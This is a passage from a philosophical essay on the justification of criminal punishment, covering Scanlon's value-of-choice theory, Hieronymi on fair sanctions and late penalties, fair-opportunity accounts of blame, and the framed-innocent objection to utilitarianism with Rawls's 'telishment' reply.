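| Social goal | Safe drinking water | Safety of people and their possessions |
| Risk that the policy creates | Contamination | Punishment |
| "Affected area" | The old dump, the route and the new site | All the activities that the law forbids |
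| Protection for those who stay out | Careful digging, covered trucks | Due process |
| Help with staying out | Signs, fences, guards | Publicity for the law, moral education, the chance of a decent life without crime, limits on entrapment |

In both cases, the goal must be important enough to justify creating the risk and making the affected area dangerous to enter. The safeguards must also protect people well enough from the new danger. If both conditions hold, the person who suffers has no complaint, and nobody needs to claim that he deserved it.

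But Scanlon also describes two differences. One is that the state harms offenders intentionally. The town wants the climber to stay healthy, whereas a court that let every convicted burglar go free would not be punishing anyone. Scanlon believes that harming people intentionally is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent harm, so punishment needs a stronger justification than the waste policy does. An agent that cares only about welfare cannot make this distinction, because a year of misery is the same loss of welfare whether or not anyone intended it.

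If the state can provide the stronger justification, a kind of forfeiture follows. The burglar gives up his right not to suffer the prescribed penalty, because justifying the institution includes justifying its penalties for people who meet its conditions. The climber gives up no such right, so she can still claim rescue or medical treatment unless another justified policy rules this out. Scanlon concludes that particular institutions create forfeiture, so it can't be used to justify them.

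### Assault, whistling and driving on the other side

The other difference makes punishment easier to justify. When the town closes its streets for the waste trucks, residents lose something, such as a walk or an afternoon in the garden, and officials must consider that loss. Outlawing assault also makes an "area" dangerous to enter. But Scanlon argues that, insofar as the forbidden activities are morally wrong, losing the ability to engage in them safely is not "a morally cognizable loss". This is the main point at which his justification of punishment depends on wrongdoing.

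Three bans help to show what the idea of wrongdoing contributes. Suppose a town bans assault, whistling in the street, and driving on the right where everyone else drives on the left. It publicises all three bans equally well, and all are easy to obey. Jailing a whistler for a week would still clearly be harder to justify than jailing an attacker, so a fair opportunity to avoid punishment isn't enough to justify it.

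One reason is that the whistling ban has no purpose. To see whether the lost option also matters, suppose a foundation will pay the town a small grant for suppressing either whistling or assault. The town must justify the penalties in both cases. It must also ask whether the grant is worth the lost pleasure of whistling, but it doesn't have to ask the same about the lost pleasure of hitting people.

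The wrongness of assault would explain this contrast, as long as assault would be wrong even without the ban. If breaking the law were enough to make whistling wrong, the council could make the whistlers' loss disappear just by passing the law, and passing any ban would help to justify it.

For the driving ban, the low value of the lost option seems to be enough. Driving on the right was innocent before people settled on a side of the road. It now endangers others and is usually wrong, but even if it weren't wrong, drivers would lose very little from the ban, because hardly anyone wants to drive into oncoming traffic. Even on an empty road, where driving on the right would endanger nobody, a driver who has to keep left loses almost nothing.

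Low value doesn't explain the case of assault so well. Someone bent on revenge may want to beat up his enemy far more than most people want to whistle. Scanlon could appeal to what he calls normalized value, the rough standard value we give a type of choice in moral argument, whatever particular people think of it. For example, he says that choosing one's own clothes is very important and choosing other people's clothes much less so. But even a small standard value would count against the ban, and Scanlon claims that the attacker's loss doesn't count at all.

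A better explanation is that people have entitlements. The attacker has no claim on his victim's body, so banning assault takes away nothing that was his, whereas nobody has a comparable claim to the whistler's silence. However, people morally owe it to one another to respect such entitlements, and violating them is wrong. The appeal to entitlements therefore describes what is wrong with assault rather than replacing the concept of wrongness.

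In Scanlon's contractualism, assault is wrong because potential victims could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. We reach that conclusion partly by comparing their reasons with the attacker's, which may be why nobody has to weigh the attacker's interest again when designing the criminal law.

A welfare-only agent can use only one of these explanations, the low value of the lost option. It will usually ban assault, because the injuries outweigh what attackers gain. But it must count the attackers' loss from the ban, unless it has a reason to exclude offenders' gains. It will also ban whistling if the grant is large enough.

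A coordination-rule agent can recognise entitlements that belong to a useful system of rules, such as a right of way at a junction, so it can account for the driving ban. But it can't recognise entitlements that people have before there are any rules. If the grant makes general silence useful, the agent will see no difference in kind between the whistler and the attacker, since both broke a rule that was worth keeping.

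### Excuses and the milk seller

If a penal system is fair partly because people can choose to avoid its penalties, it must make allowances for people who were in no position to choose well. Scanlon explains excuses this way. Ignorance, panic and lack of time weaken the connection between what people do and what they really want. Threats can do the same, but more often they make a choice less valuable by leaving only bad options, as when a bank clerk opens the safe at gunpoint.

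On this account, the law does not have to accept an excuse whenever a choice is poor. The burden that accepting it would place on other people also matters, so excuses can differ between institutions. Scanlon treats people who are too young or too ill to govern themselves by reasons in a similar way. The threat of punishment is unlikely to deter them, so it gives them little protection. The state must protect them from punishment, just as the town would have to post guards to keep people with Alzheimer's disease away from the waste.

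An agent that cares only about welfare could reach some of the same results. Scanlon discusses Richard Brandt, a utilitarian who would excuse anyone whose act doesn't show defective motives. People could then be almost certain of avoiding punishment as long as their motives were sound, and Brandt counts this assurance as a benefit. Scanlon objects that Brandt treats the assurance only as a contribution to general welfare, when it is a matter of fairness to each person.

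Scanlon admits that the value of choice doesn't explain everything about excuses. Punishment partly expresses blame, and it is especially inappropriate to blame someone who thought and acted exactly as the law requires. Such a person is excused because their attitude was not at fault, regardless of any burden that allowing the excuse places on others. But Scanlon doesn't think the need to express blame can justify prison, since people could express it by sending the offender weeds, as they send flowers to a friend.

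Scanlon gives the example of a strict liability law that penalises anyone who sells adulterated milk, however careful they were. A seller enters the affected area simply by going into the milk business. If the law is justified, by doing so he gives up his right not to be penalised when his milk turns out to be impure. Scanlon thinks such laws are harder to justify than laws that require fault, because the affected area now includes running an honest dairy. People are morally entitled to do that, and losing the ability to do it safely is a real loss.

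On Scanlon's theory, this loss may be worth accepting if the milk is for babies and careful sellers rarely break the law. So a state can sometimes justify penalizing someone who has done nothing wrong, although it has more to justify. His remarks about blame suggest a limit. A fine that carries no censure seems defensible, but a prison sentence that condemns a conscientious dairyman as a poisoner would be much harder to defend.

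In *Contractualism and Punishment*, Li mentions a more ordinary offence of the same kind. In Hong Kong, it is illegal for shops to hand out plastic bags without charging a levy. Giving away bags wasn't obviously wrong before the law forbade it, and Li concludes that such laws can't exist only to punish people who deserve it. Shopkeepers lose a little freedom to give bags away, and the state has to show that reducing plastic waste is worth that loss. Either of the agents without a concept of wrongdoing could assess the levy in much the same way.

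### How severe the penalty can be, and in what society

Li uses Scanlon's contractualism to defend punishment as a deterrent, provided that the state can justify its policy to everyone affected, including the people it punishes. Li thinks the state can do this only in a largely just society.

An imaginary lottery illustrates this condition. Five patients are about to die, each because a different organ is failing. They agree to draw lots so that the loser's organs can save the other four, which raises each patient's chance of survival from zero to 80%. Li thinks this agreement is permissible. But suppose someone rigs the draw so that one patient has a 40% chance of losing. He would still be better off taking part than dying for certain, but the unfairness gives him a reason to refuse. Similarly, poor people may benefit from a threat that reduces crime and still reasonably reject it, if an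 unjust society has made them more likely to offend.

A welfare-only agent would advise the patient to accept the rigged lottery if no fair one were available. It would also keep the deterrent if everyone were better off with it, although it might prefer to spend money on reducing poverty.

Li also argues that contractualism limits the severity of sentences. In one example, a city depends on tourism, and a few skilful pickpockets have frightened the tourists away. Schools and hospitals close, and patients die. A life sentence for the one pickpocket the police have caught might deter the others, but Li says the court could not justify it to him. Although he could have avoided stealing wallets, he could not have foreseen that his thefts would help to ruin the city's economy.

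That explains why the court shouldn't hold him responsible for the closed hospitals, but it doesn't show that he lacked a fair opportunity to avoid the sentence. If posters at every tram stop had announced life imprisonment for pickpockets, he could easily have avoided it by not stealing. Requiring a fair opportunity to avoid a penalty therefore doesn't limit how severe the penalty can be.

Li limits punishment by appealing to what he calls negative desert, a version of the weaker retributivism that uses desert only to set limits. It rules out a very long sentence for a pickpocket because he does not deserve one. But judging how long is too long presumably requires some view of how serious the theft was and how much the thief was to blame. A contractualist could try to avoid relying on such a view by comparing the pickpocket's loss with what any one other person would gain from the harsher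 sentence. In Li's city, though, some of those people are dying for lack of a hospital, so the comparison might not favour the pickpocket.

### People whom no warning helps

Voorhoeve also objects to the value of choice. He calls the climber Curious and asks readers to choose between two information campaigns. The first sends everybody a plain warning, which arouses Curious's interest, and she gets severe emphysema. The second uses vivid pictures that would keep even Curious at home, but the pictures are expensive, so this campaign never reaches the walker, who suffers equally badly. The officials know that one person will be harmed either way, but not who.

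Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer the plain warning, because Curious could avoid the harm by choosing appropriately, whereas the uninformed walker could not. The value of choice doesn't seem to support this preference, because the plain warning did not make Curious safer and she would have been better off hearing nothing.

Scanlon anticipated this difficulty in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He argued that moral principles should rest on reasons that people have in general, and that people in general have reason to want a warning because it usually keeps them safe. Part of his defence was that accounting for individual differences would require too much information. Voorhoeve replies that the officials don't need to know anything about particular residents. Governments already study how whole populations respond to warnings, such as pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

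Voorhoeve instead values an opportunity by what the person could achieve with it, and reduces that value if she is strongly disposed to misuse it. Curious is in some danger from her curiosity, but she is still better placed than the walker, who has no real chance to protect himself.

The objection matters for punishment because the people in prison are those whom the threat of prison failed to deter. Scanlon felt the difficulty himself, and wrote at the end of his lectures that he sometimes thought choice must have a further significance, perhaps closer to what the Forfeiture View was meant to capture. At other times he thought it an advantage of his theory that people can't say "You asked for this" to an offender, only "There but for the grace of God go I".

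In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) calls his early rejection of all appeals to desert too quick. But his later view that people can deserve blame, though not suffering, doesn't supply that further significance.

Stemplowska (2013), in *Harmful Choices*, criticised both Scanlon and Voorhoeve for basing the significance of choice on its value to the chooser. Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, answered that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism deals with risk. He also compared warnings with vaccines, an analogy Stemplowska describes in detail in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*. Suppose a vaccine works for 95% of people, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. It gives everyone some protection, including those who later fall ill. If a random 95% instead get a perfect vaccine and the rest get a placebo, the rest have no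 protection. The plain warning is like the imperfect vaccine. The vivid campaign is like the second scheme, and the walker is one of those who get the placebo.

Stemplowska objects that before anyone gets an injection, each person has the same 95% chance under both schemes. Officials can also often tell who will ignore a warning, and telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned doesn't protect her from it. The warning also drew Curious to the site, so a closer analogy would be a vaccine that prevents the disease but drives 5% of people to suicide. People like Curious do seem to exist. After forecasters warned Sydney of a tsunami in 2010, hundreds of people stood on the beaches waiting for it, and some swam out to meet it.

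The suicide analogy applies less well to criminal law, since few people burgle houses because burglary is illegal. The point about predictability is more troubling, because a court may know from a man's record that threats have never had any effect on him. It is hard to see how one more threat gave him a fair opportunity to avoid prison.

Stemplowska's own solution is to look at people's attitudes. Suppose someone visits the waste site assuming that public rescue and health services will look after her if anything goes wrong. She is prepared to impose burdens on others that they should not have to bear, and Stemplowska thinks they shouldn't end up worse off because she disregards their interests. The visitor can therefore be responsible for her injury even if causes outside her control made her act as she did.

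A similar argument would apply to most burglars, including those whom no threat could deter. But it depends on a moral fault in how they treat other people, and on a view about which burdens people owe it to one another to bear. An agent that cares only about welfare could treat a burglar's disregard for others as evidence that he will burgle again, but not as a reason for him, rather than anyone else, to bear the burden.

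## The late essay: why a fair penalty must be avoidable

A teacher takes ten marks off every essay that arrives late. Most people would call this fair only if the students had a decent chance to hand their essays in on time. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, asks why that chance matters. Scanlon had explained in general why people want outcomes to depend on their choices, but Hieronymi asks only about sanctions. Her main example, the late penalty, suits the question of whether punishment needs a concept of wrongdoing, because a student who misses a deadline has usually not wronged anyone.

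### Why "they don't deserve it" is not an answer

The quick answer is that students don't deserve a penalty they couldn't avoid. Hieronymi thinks this could mean two things. In what she calls the deflationary sense, saying that a student deserves to lose ten marks just means that it is fair to take them. The quick answer then explains nothing, like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has the power to cause sleep.

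In the substantive sense, desert is a separate fact that gives people a reason to think the penalty is fair. That leaves open why a student deserves a penalty only if she could have avoided it. A believer in desert may reply that this needs no explanation, just as we don't need to explain why pain is bad. Hieronymi finds that opaque. It makes sense to ask why a student deserves to lose ten marks for being late, and a good answer would already show why taking the marks is fair, so desert would have nothing left to explain.

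Her opponents can point out that she also has to take some principle as basic, and hers is that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. But she can use this principle to explain why avoidability matters, whereas the believer in substantive desert has only asserted that it does.

### A burden with no purpose

The golden rule applies to a teacher who penalises late essays, because she chooses to burden other people. Nobody imposes a hangover as a penalty for drinking, so people don't complain that it is unfair. On its own, the golden rule appeals to empathy, and Kant noted that a convicted criminal could use it to beg his judge for special treatment. Hieronymi therefore interprets it as a demand for general principles that treat everyone's interests symmetrically and serve each person adequately well. Some interests, which Hieronymi calls "silenced", don't count at all. For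 example, a student may enjoy belittling his classmates, but no principle could protect that enjoyment and still treat them as his equals.

The teacher has a reason to burden her students with a late penalty because it encourages them to meet the deadline. When they do, they all get about the same time to write, and she can return the essays while her comments are still useful. But the penalty can't encourage a student who is in hospital. Deducting marks from that student's essay would harm her for no purpose, and the teacher could treat her better with little burden on anyone else. For Hieronymi, this is why a fair sanction normally has to be avoidable.

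An agent that cares only about welfare would accept this reasoning, since a pointless burden makes someone worse off and nobody better off. It could disagree with Hieronymi only where an unavoidable burden does some good.

Hieronymi's principle also limits how severe a penalty can be. A teacher could not fairly impoverish everyone who hands in late work, even if she applied the rule to everyone. Any student might miss the deadline through bad luck or be falsely accused, and that risk would far outweigh the benefit of punctual essays. The demand for a fair opportunity to avoid punishment has no such limit, and would allow a life sentence for a pickpocket who had read the warnings. Hieronymi's principle also considers the risk to a passenger whom the police mistake for a pickpocket, which counts against such a sentence. But this reason for sparing real pickpockets would disappear if the police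 stopped making mistakes.

### Three people who miss a deadline

Hieronymi holds that facing a choice that would have avoided the penalty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a student to have had an adequate opportunity to avoid it, although it is natural to think it is both.

Suppose a teacher sets an essay at short notice, in a week when a student has several family and religious events that matter a great deal to her. She decides to attend them and hand the essay in late. She knew about the penalty and could have written the essay on time, but penalising her may still be unfair, because she would have had to give up too much to avoid the penalty. Having a choice is therefore not enough to make a penalty fair.

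Another student sleeps through the deadline. He had no choice to make at that moment, but perhaps he could have gone to bed earlier, and the penalty encourages students to do that. Hieronymi then imagines a student who manages his time well, owns a reliable alarm clock and planned to submit early, but everything went wrong and he overslept. In one sense he could still have avoided the penalty, for example by setting a third alarm. When he says there was nothing he could have done, he means that he did everything anyone could reasonably expect of him.

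Although it seems that the teacher should excuse him, she can't easily distinguish him from a careless student with a good story. If she relies on her impressions, she may favour students she likes or believe a skilful liar. If she investigates his morning, she invades his privacy. She could allow everyone one late essay, but this would weaken the deadline and wouldn't help someone who has bad luck twice. Hieronymi concludes that making an exception may do more harm than the lost marks. If so, the penalty can be fair to him even though he made no bad choice, so having a choice isn't necessary either. The student in hospital is different because the teacher can excuse her without these problems.

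Hieronymi's third case is Professor Procrastinate, who always returns his library books late and, she stipulates, cannot do otherwise. She still thinks the library could probably fine him and eventually stop lending him books, so that he has to work in the library. Her verdict depends on details such as how scarce the books are, how many people share his weakness and whether it brings stigma or disadvantage. Although no threat will make him punctual, refusing to lend to him keeps books available for other readers. Continuing to fine him without changing his behaviour would be harder to defend, unless exempting people like him would be burdensome.

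We could say that bad luck makes an opportunity inadequate, in which case the conscientious oversleeper can be fairly penalised without having had an adequate opportunity to avoid the penalty. Hieronymi prefers to say that his opportunity was adequate because penalising him is fair. This preserves the slogan that fair sanctions require an adequate opportunity to avoid them, but it means she can't use the adequacy of an opportunity to show that a penalty is fair. A penalty's fairness depends on whether the policy treats everyone's interests symmetrically and adequately well.

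### Fairness and the sum of welfare

Doing well enough by each person is different from producing the largest total. Suppose one student in a class of 100, Nadia, looks after a sick brother at night and is certain to hand in an essay late. The teacher can't tell her from students who invent excuses. She can take five marks off late essays or fail anyone who submits one. The harsher rule makes the other students more punctual, so they get their essays back sooner. The numbers measure how well each student's term goes.

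| | Five marks off | Failing the course |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other 99 students | 10 | 11 |
| Nadia | 5 | −55 |
| Total | 995 | 1,034 |

An agent that adds up welfare will choose the harsher rule. Hieronymi's principle supports the milder one, because slightly faster feedback for Nadia's classmates can't justify such a heavy burden on her.

The contrast is less sharp if nobody knows who will be unlucky. If each student had the same 1% chance of being in Nadia's position, each could expect 10.34 under the harsher rule and 9.95 under the milder one. Hieronymi weighs the risk that a sanction creates for each person against its benefits, so she might have to accept the harsher rule. To reject it, she would have to say that some outcomes are too bad to risk imposing, even when the chance is small. Her phrase "adequately well" allows this but doesn't specify the limit.

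An agent that cares only about welfare doesn't have to judge rules by total welfare. It could give extra weight to the worst-off student and choose the milder rule, but it would do so because the resulting distribution is better, not because Nadia has a claim against the teacher. On Hieronymi's account, a sanction can be fair even when the person who bears it has done nothing morally wrong, but the person imposing it still needs some idea of what people owe to one another.

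### Whether a late penalty is only a price

Many people will feel that the conscientious oversleeper doesn't deserve to lose marks, even if the teacher can't run the course any other way. They may call the penalty fair in practice but not truly fair, because in a perfect world an all-knowing teacher would penalise only students who had made bad choices. Hieronymi traces this feeling to the belief that people should be able to keep bad things from happening to them by choosing well. She calls this belief a noble fantasy, since no human institution could make life fair in that way.

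The critic can reply that late penalties and library fines are the wrong examples because they are just prices. A student who goes to a party instead of writing her essay gives up marks for the party. A moral sanction may take the same money or restrict the same movements, but it also carries a special significance that an unlucky person shouldn't have to bear.

Hieronymi accepts that sanctions as she has described them are pricing systems. The term is slightly misleading, since a price in the strict sense is a charge for something permitted. She also says that a deadline sets a reasonable expectation, and a student who misses it has failed to meet that expectation. But she agrees that deducting marks doesn't condemn anybody, and she tries to work out what condemnation would add.

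### Condemnation and moral freedom

Hieronymi opposes the idea of condemnation she reconstructs. She hopes that explaining it clearly will make it easier to give up.

The reconstruction depends on an assumption she calls moral freedom, which is that people can always do what morality requires of them, whatever their history or psychology. Kant made this assumption when he imagined a prince threatening to hang a man unless he gave false evidence against an innocent person. Kant thought the man must admit that he could refuse, even if he wasn't sure that he would. To make the assumption plausible, Hieronymi limits moral duties to choices, because nobody can guarantee outcomes, and exempts people who are unable to choose well. Her argument then goes as follows:

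1. Suppose a sanction applies only to immoral choices. Nobody can say that avoiding it would have cost too much, because calling a choice wrong already implies that those costs didn't justify it.
2. If people are morally free, nobody incurs the sanction through bad luck.
3. Suppose also that there are no false accusations. The only people at risk are then those who choose to do wrong, and all of them could and should avoid it.
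4. Limiting the sanction for their sake would therefore protect an interest in doing wrong more cheaply. A fair principle can't count that interest, any more than it can count the pleasure of belittling people.

So the wrongdoer's own interests no longer limit what others can fairly do to him as a sanction. Hieronymi suggests that this is what people mean by condemnation, or by saying that someone deserves punishment in a basic way. If a burglar objects that five years in prison is unfair to him, others can answer that he only had to stay out of other people's houses. He "cannot ask for justice, but only mercy" on his own behalf.

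One objection is that people will sometimes do wrong even if they are always free not to, so they have reason to want protection from very harsh sanctions. Hieronymi replies that morally free people can predict their wrongdoing but can't plan for it in good faith. If the burglar asks for a lighter penalty in case he burgles someone, his future victim can tell him that a better plan is not to do it. His prediction might even be a reason for a harsher penalty, to help him more in resisting temptation.

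The conclusion is less brutal in practice than it sounds. Real courts convict innocent people, so sanctions must still be no harsher than their purpose requires. The burglar can object that an excessive sentence endangers people who are falsely accused, and also that it is cruel. Condemnation affects whose interests make a sentence unfair, but it doesn't make harsher sentences fair.

Hieronymi acknowledges that she hasn't explained why anyone would think a wrongdoer's suffering is good. Her reconstruction therefore gives Kant's islanders no reason to hang the last murderer. At most, it shows that he couldn't complain that hanging him would be unfair to him. But it does give moral wrongdoing a role that breaking a useful rule can't fill, because the interests of a student who hands in an essay late still count in full, as do Procrastinate's. An agent that cares only about welfare would still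 count the murderer's interests too, so it could never condemn him in this sense.

Hieronymi rejects condemnation because she doesn't believe in moral freedom. She thinks people sometimes can't do what they ought to do, just as Procrastinate can't return his books. They can then reasonably plan for their own failures, and a fair system of sanctions has to consider how it will burden them. She admits that this reply is incomplete. Most people who do wrong could have avoided it, so it might still be right to condemn them and exempt only the weak. Hieronymi thinks that would be a mistake but says she can't yet state clearly why. She suggests that a sanction can't produce a truly moral choice, because people make such choices for moral reasons, not to escape a penalty. That may show that sanctions are a poor way to improve people's motives, but it doesn't explain why the interests of wrongdoers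 who could have done better should still count.

### Whether blame needs a fair opportunity too

Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that people can deserve blame or punishment for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity not to commit it. Their condition concerns the opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, rather than a sanction.

People have a fair chance to avoid a penalty only if they can recognise that an act is wrong and act on that knowledge. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a man so afraid of public places that he wouldn't leave home for his daughter's wedding, though he would if the house were on fire. Brink and Nelkin would excuse him for staying at home, because an ability that he could use only in a fire isn't enough. The situation must also be free of severe pressure. A woman who drives a getaway car because robbers have threatened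 her child may have both abilities, but she had no fair chance to refuse. R. Jay Wallace similarly holds that whether it is fair to hold people responsible depends on whether they can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly, not on free will.

Brink and Nelkin support their principle by comparing strict liability with retroactive law. It is unfair to convict people under a law that didn't exist when they acted, because they had no chance to obey it. Brink and Nelkin think it is also unfair to convict people who did everything they could to obey. Their view would rule out a criminal conviction for Scanlon's careful milk seller, although they note that civil law sometimes makes people pay damages without fault. They could also agree with Hieronymi that a teacher may take marks from the conscientious oversleeper if she doesn't blame him.

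Their principle concerns the opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, so it can't replace the concept of wrongdoing. They considered basing responsibility on the opportunity to avoid blame instead, but rejected this partly because explaining who is blameworthy in terms of avoiding blame would be circular.

One objection to the principle comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who denied that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Suppose a woman decides to steal a bicycle, and a hidden observer would have made her steal it if she had hesitated. She couldn't have avoided the theft, yet she seems fully to blame, because the observer never intervened. Brink and Nelkin reply that she had the general ability to refrain and that nothing impaired it when she acted. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the principle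 can't explain why it matters whether wrongdoers know that they are doing wrong. The difficulty is clear in Brink and Nelkin's joint paper, which requires only the ability to recognise wrongdoing. Someone who could have realised that her act was wrong, but sincerely didn't, has the same ability as someone who knew.

Hieronymi made her own objection earlier, in *The Force and Fairness of Blame* (2004). She argued that blame consists largely of judgments, and that an accurate judgment can't be unfair just because it hurts. Her example is a coworker who constantly belittles and manipulates people. A bad upbringing has left the coworker unable to treat others with respect, and it pains her that they think badly of her. It may be unfair that she became this way, but her colleagues aren't being unfair when they notice how she treats them, just as it isn't unfair to distrust someone who always lets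 people down. Hieronymi then imagines a harmless pill that erases selected judgments. If it were unfair for the coworker to suffer from her colleagues' opinion, they would seem to have a duty to take the pill, and Hieronymi finds that implausible.

Brink and Nelkin could accept part of this. They think hard feelings may be appropriate towards someone whose malice comes from a serious mental illness, but that resentment is not, because it implies that the person is accountable for what he did. Hieronymi thinks resentment marks the importance of someone's ill will and needn't imply that he could have behaved better.

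The dispute matters less for punishment than for blame. Hieronymi agrees that shunning, sanctioning and punishing people are voluntary acts, and that these acts can be unfair because of the burdens they impose. An employer who dismisses the coworker can't defend doing so just by showing that his low opinion of her is accurate.

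## The framed innocent: whether welfare alone forbids punishing someone who did nothing

Kant's murderer, the student with the late essay and even the careful milk seller all did what they were sanctioned for. In 1957 the philosopher H.J. McCloskey described a case in which the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people, but only by framing and executing an innocent man. McCloskey meant the case as an objection to utilitarianism, because if only welfare matters, it seems that the sheriff ought to execute him.

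The Australian utilitarian J.J.C. Smart discusses the case in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He says that in real cases a utilitarian can usually agree with ordinary moral feeling. Someone might discover the sheriff's dishonesty, and the town's loss of respect for the law could do more harm than the riots. The sheriff also knows that the man will die but thinks the riots are only probable. McCloskey responded by giving the sheriff first-rate evidence that nobody will find out, and Smart concedes that anyone can strengthen the example in this way until none of the utilitarian's replies work.

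### The sheriff's sum

Suppose there is a 90% chance of a riot that would kill six people. If the sheriff does nothing, 5.4 people will die on average. Framing someone will certainly prevent the riot, but it will cause one death and carry a 20% chance of exposure. Suppose exposure would do as much damage as ten deaths, because witnesses would stop coming forward and other mobs would learn that threats work. The expected harm from framing is then equivalent to 1 + (0.2 × 10), or 3.0 deaths, which is 2.4 fewer than from doing nothing, even after counting the risk to public trust.

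The man's innocence does not appear in this calculation. The Oxford philosopher E.F. Carritt, who raised a similar objection in 1947, thought a utilitarian could find only one defect in hanging an innocent man as an example to others. The defect would be that he was less likely than a real criminal to commit such a crime in future, so hanging him would prevent slightly less crime. An agent that cares only about welfare would treat guilt as evidence about what someone will do next.

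Now suppose the town gives its officials standing permission to frame people whenever they judge it necessary, and in half the cases they are wrong because the crowd would have gone home anyway. Each framing then prevents only 2.7 deaths on average but still causes 3.0, so the town would do better without the permission. The permission would be worthwhile only if the officials were right in more than five cases out of nine.

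### Telishment

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, defended utilitarianism by judging the institution instead of the single act. He asked who, in Carritt's example, is supposed to decide that an innocent man should hang. It might be a judge, the legislature or a group of private citizens, but the rules of some institution must give them the authority. A utilitarian then has to ask whether that institution would benefit society in the long run.

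Rawls imagined such an institution and called it "telishment". Senior judges, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, may arrange a trial to condemn an innocent man if they think this is best for society and there is a wave of offences like the one he is charged with. Rawls thought the hazards were obvious. Officials whose work consists of deceiving the public would be hard to check. Anyone who heard about a conviction would wonder whether the court had punished the man or telished him, whether to feel sorry for him, and whether the same thing might happen to them.

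Telishment would also weaken deterrence. Rawls compared punishment to a price system, which steers people away from certain acts by letting them know the price. If penalties also fall on people who did nothing, they are like prices that change at random from day to day, or that customers learn only after agreeing to buy.

This is why Rawls justified a practice separately from the acts that fall under it. In his illustration, a boy asks his father why J is in jail, and the father answers that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father answers that it lets people sleep in peace. A judge can give only the first kind of answer, and may not consider whether convicting this innocent man would be useful.

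To explain why the judge can't reopen the question, Rawls described two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, a rule records how similar cases have usually turned out. Someone might conclude from experience that it is better not to tell dying patients what is wrong with them, and then make an exception for a patient who would want to know. On the practice conception, rules define an activity. If a baseball player asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this once, people would assume he was joking. According to Rawls, promising works similarly because people make promises to give up the freedom to do whatever later seems best.

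The protection Rawls derives is for people who have broken no law. He argues that it should satisfy retributivists, since laws that pass the utilitarian test forbid acts that would spread "terror and alarm" if people tolerated them. A retributivist who said that offenders against such laws don't deserve punishment would have to deny that those acts are wrong. This is persuasive about robbery. But a ban on free plastic bags could also pass the utilitarian test, although tolerating free bags wouldn't spread terror or alarm. Even for robbery, Rawls relies on the retributivist's belief that the act is wrong, and he doesn't derive that belief from welfare.

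### An official whom nobody will catch

Rawls's case against telishment depends on officials making mistakes and on the public knowing what officials are allowed to do. The invented numbers show what happens when one or both of these conditions are absent.

| | Deaths prevented | Cost in deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correctly judged framing | 5.4 | 3.0 | +2.4 |
| Standing permission, half the cases misjudged | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
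| Half misjudged, but no risk of exposure | 2.7 | 1.0 | +1.7 |
| Never misjudged and no risk of exposure | 5.4 | 1.0 | +4.4 |

With these numbers, officials who can keep a secret don't even have to be good at their job.

Rawls could reply that a secret permission isn't part of any practice, because the rules of a practice must be public, so the sheriff would be acting outside his office. But McCloskey's sheriff is willing to do that. The comparison with baseball also fails here. Nobody can take a fourth strike without the rules of baseball, because those rules define what a strike is, but a sheriff can hang a man without any rules. Adding that the hanging would not be a punishment doesn't help, since this is the definitional stop that Hart complained about.

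A footnote about promises suggests a better reply. A son makes a promise to his dying father about the family estate, and nobody else knows about it, so breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's trust in promises. Rawls asks the son to imagine that he could change the practice of promising. He would see that if people could break secret promises whenever this seemed best, nobody could give or ask for a kind of promise that people often want. He would therefore leave the rule alone, and as a promisor he would have to follow it.

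The same reasoning applies to trials. If the law let officials frame people whenever nobody would find out, even a trial that looked fair would reassure no one. A reformer who cared only about welfare would therefore want the law to forbid secret framing too.

That is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't show why the sheriff should follow it tonight. One secret breach won't change the law or anybody's confidence in it, and the balance in favour of framing is 4.4 lives. Smart (1956) had made the same point about promises. To a utilitarian, the harm that would follow if everyone did the same matters only if one person's act will lead others to copy it, and a secret act won't. So the best rule may forbid the act that is best on this occasion, and an agent that cares only about welfare will choose that act.

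A coordination-rule agent would be a safer sheriff. Because the rule against framing is in force, it would refuse to frame the man even if doing so would increase total welfare. But if the town adopted telishment, the same agent would administer it conscientiously.

### Moving the mob to the legislature

Rawls lets legislators weigh consequences, and Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, argues that this brings the problem back. He imagines a country where vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the state acts against blasphemy. The police and army can't stop them, and many officers sympathise. If the legislature makes blasphemy an offence, usually punished with a fine, enough vigilantes will stay at home. In another case, a party with an ideal penal policy will lose the next election to a much crueller one unless it introduces some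 pointlessly brutal punishments.

The courts in these cases convict only people who broke the law, so nobody is framed. But the legislature still sacrifices some people to satisfy others who are making unjust threats, and Byas thinks this is a large part of what was disturbing about the sheriff. He allows that supporters of Rawls could reply that giving in will encourage more threats, or that a few fines are acceptable if they prevent murders. But he points out that a utilitarian can say the same things in defence of the sheriff.

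The cases do seem to differ, because the blasphemers had fair warning and could have kept quiet, whereas the man in the sheriff's cell could do nothing to avoid being there. Byas replies that a legislature guided only by consequences might make the law retroactive. Rawls's comparison with prices is a weak objection here. It counts against retroactive laws in general because they can't influence anyone's behaviour, but these fines are meant to placate the vigilantes, and fining people for what they said last year might do that just as well.

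Byas also reports an argument by Saul Smilansky that doesn't depend on a mob or on secrecy. A legislature could require less evidence for a conviction. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 people, the courts wrongly imprison 10 people a year and 1,000 people suffer serious assaults. With a lower standard of proof, the courts wrongly imprison 50, but assaults fall to 900 because more attackers are in prison and others are deterred. If the two harms are equally bad, the total falls from 1,010 to 950. Each resident is slightly safer, and the legislature can announce the policy openly.

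Every criminal court convicts some innocent people, so utilitarians are not the only ones who accept this risk. But an agent that cares only about welfare gives no extra weight to harm that the state inflicts, so it will accept one wrongful conviction for each equally unpleasant assault it prevents.

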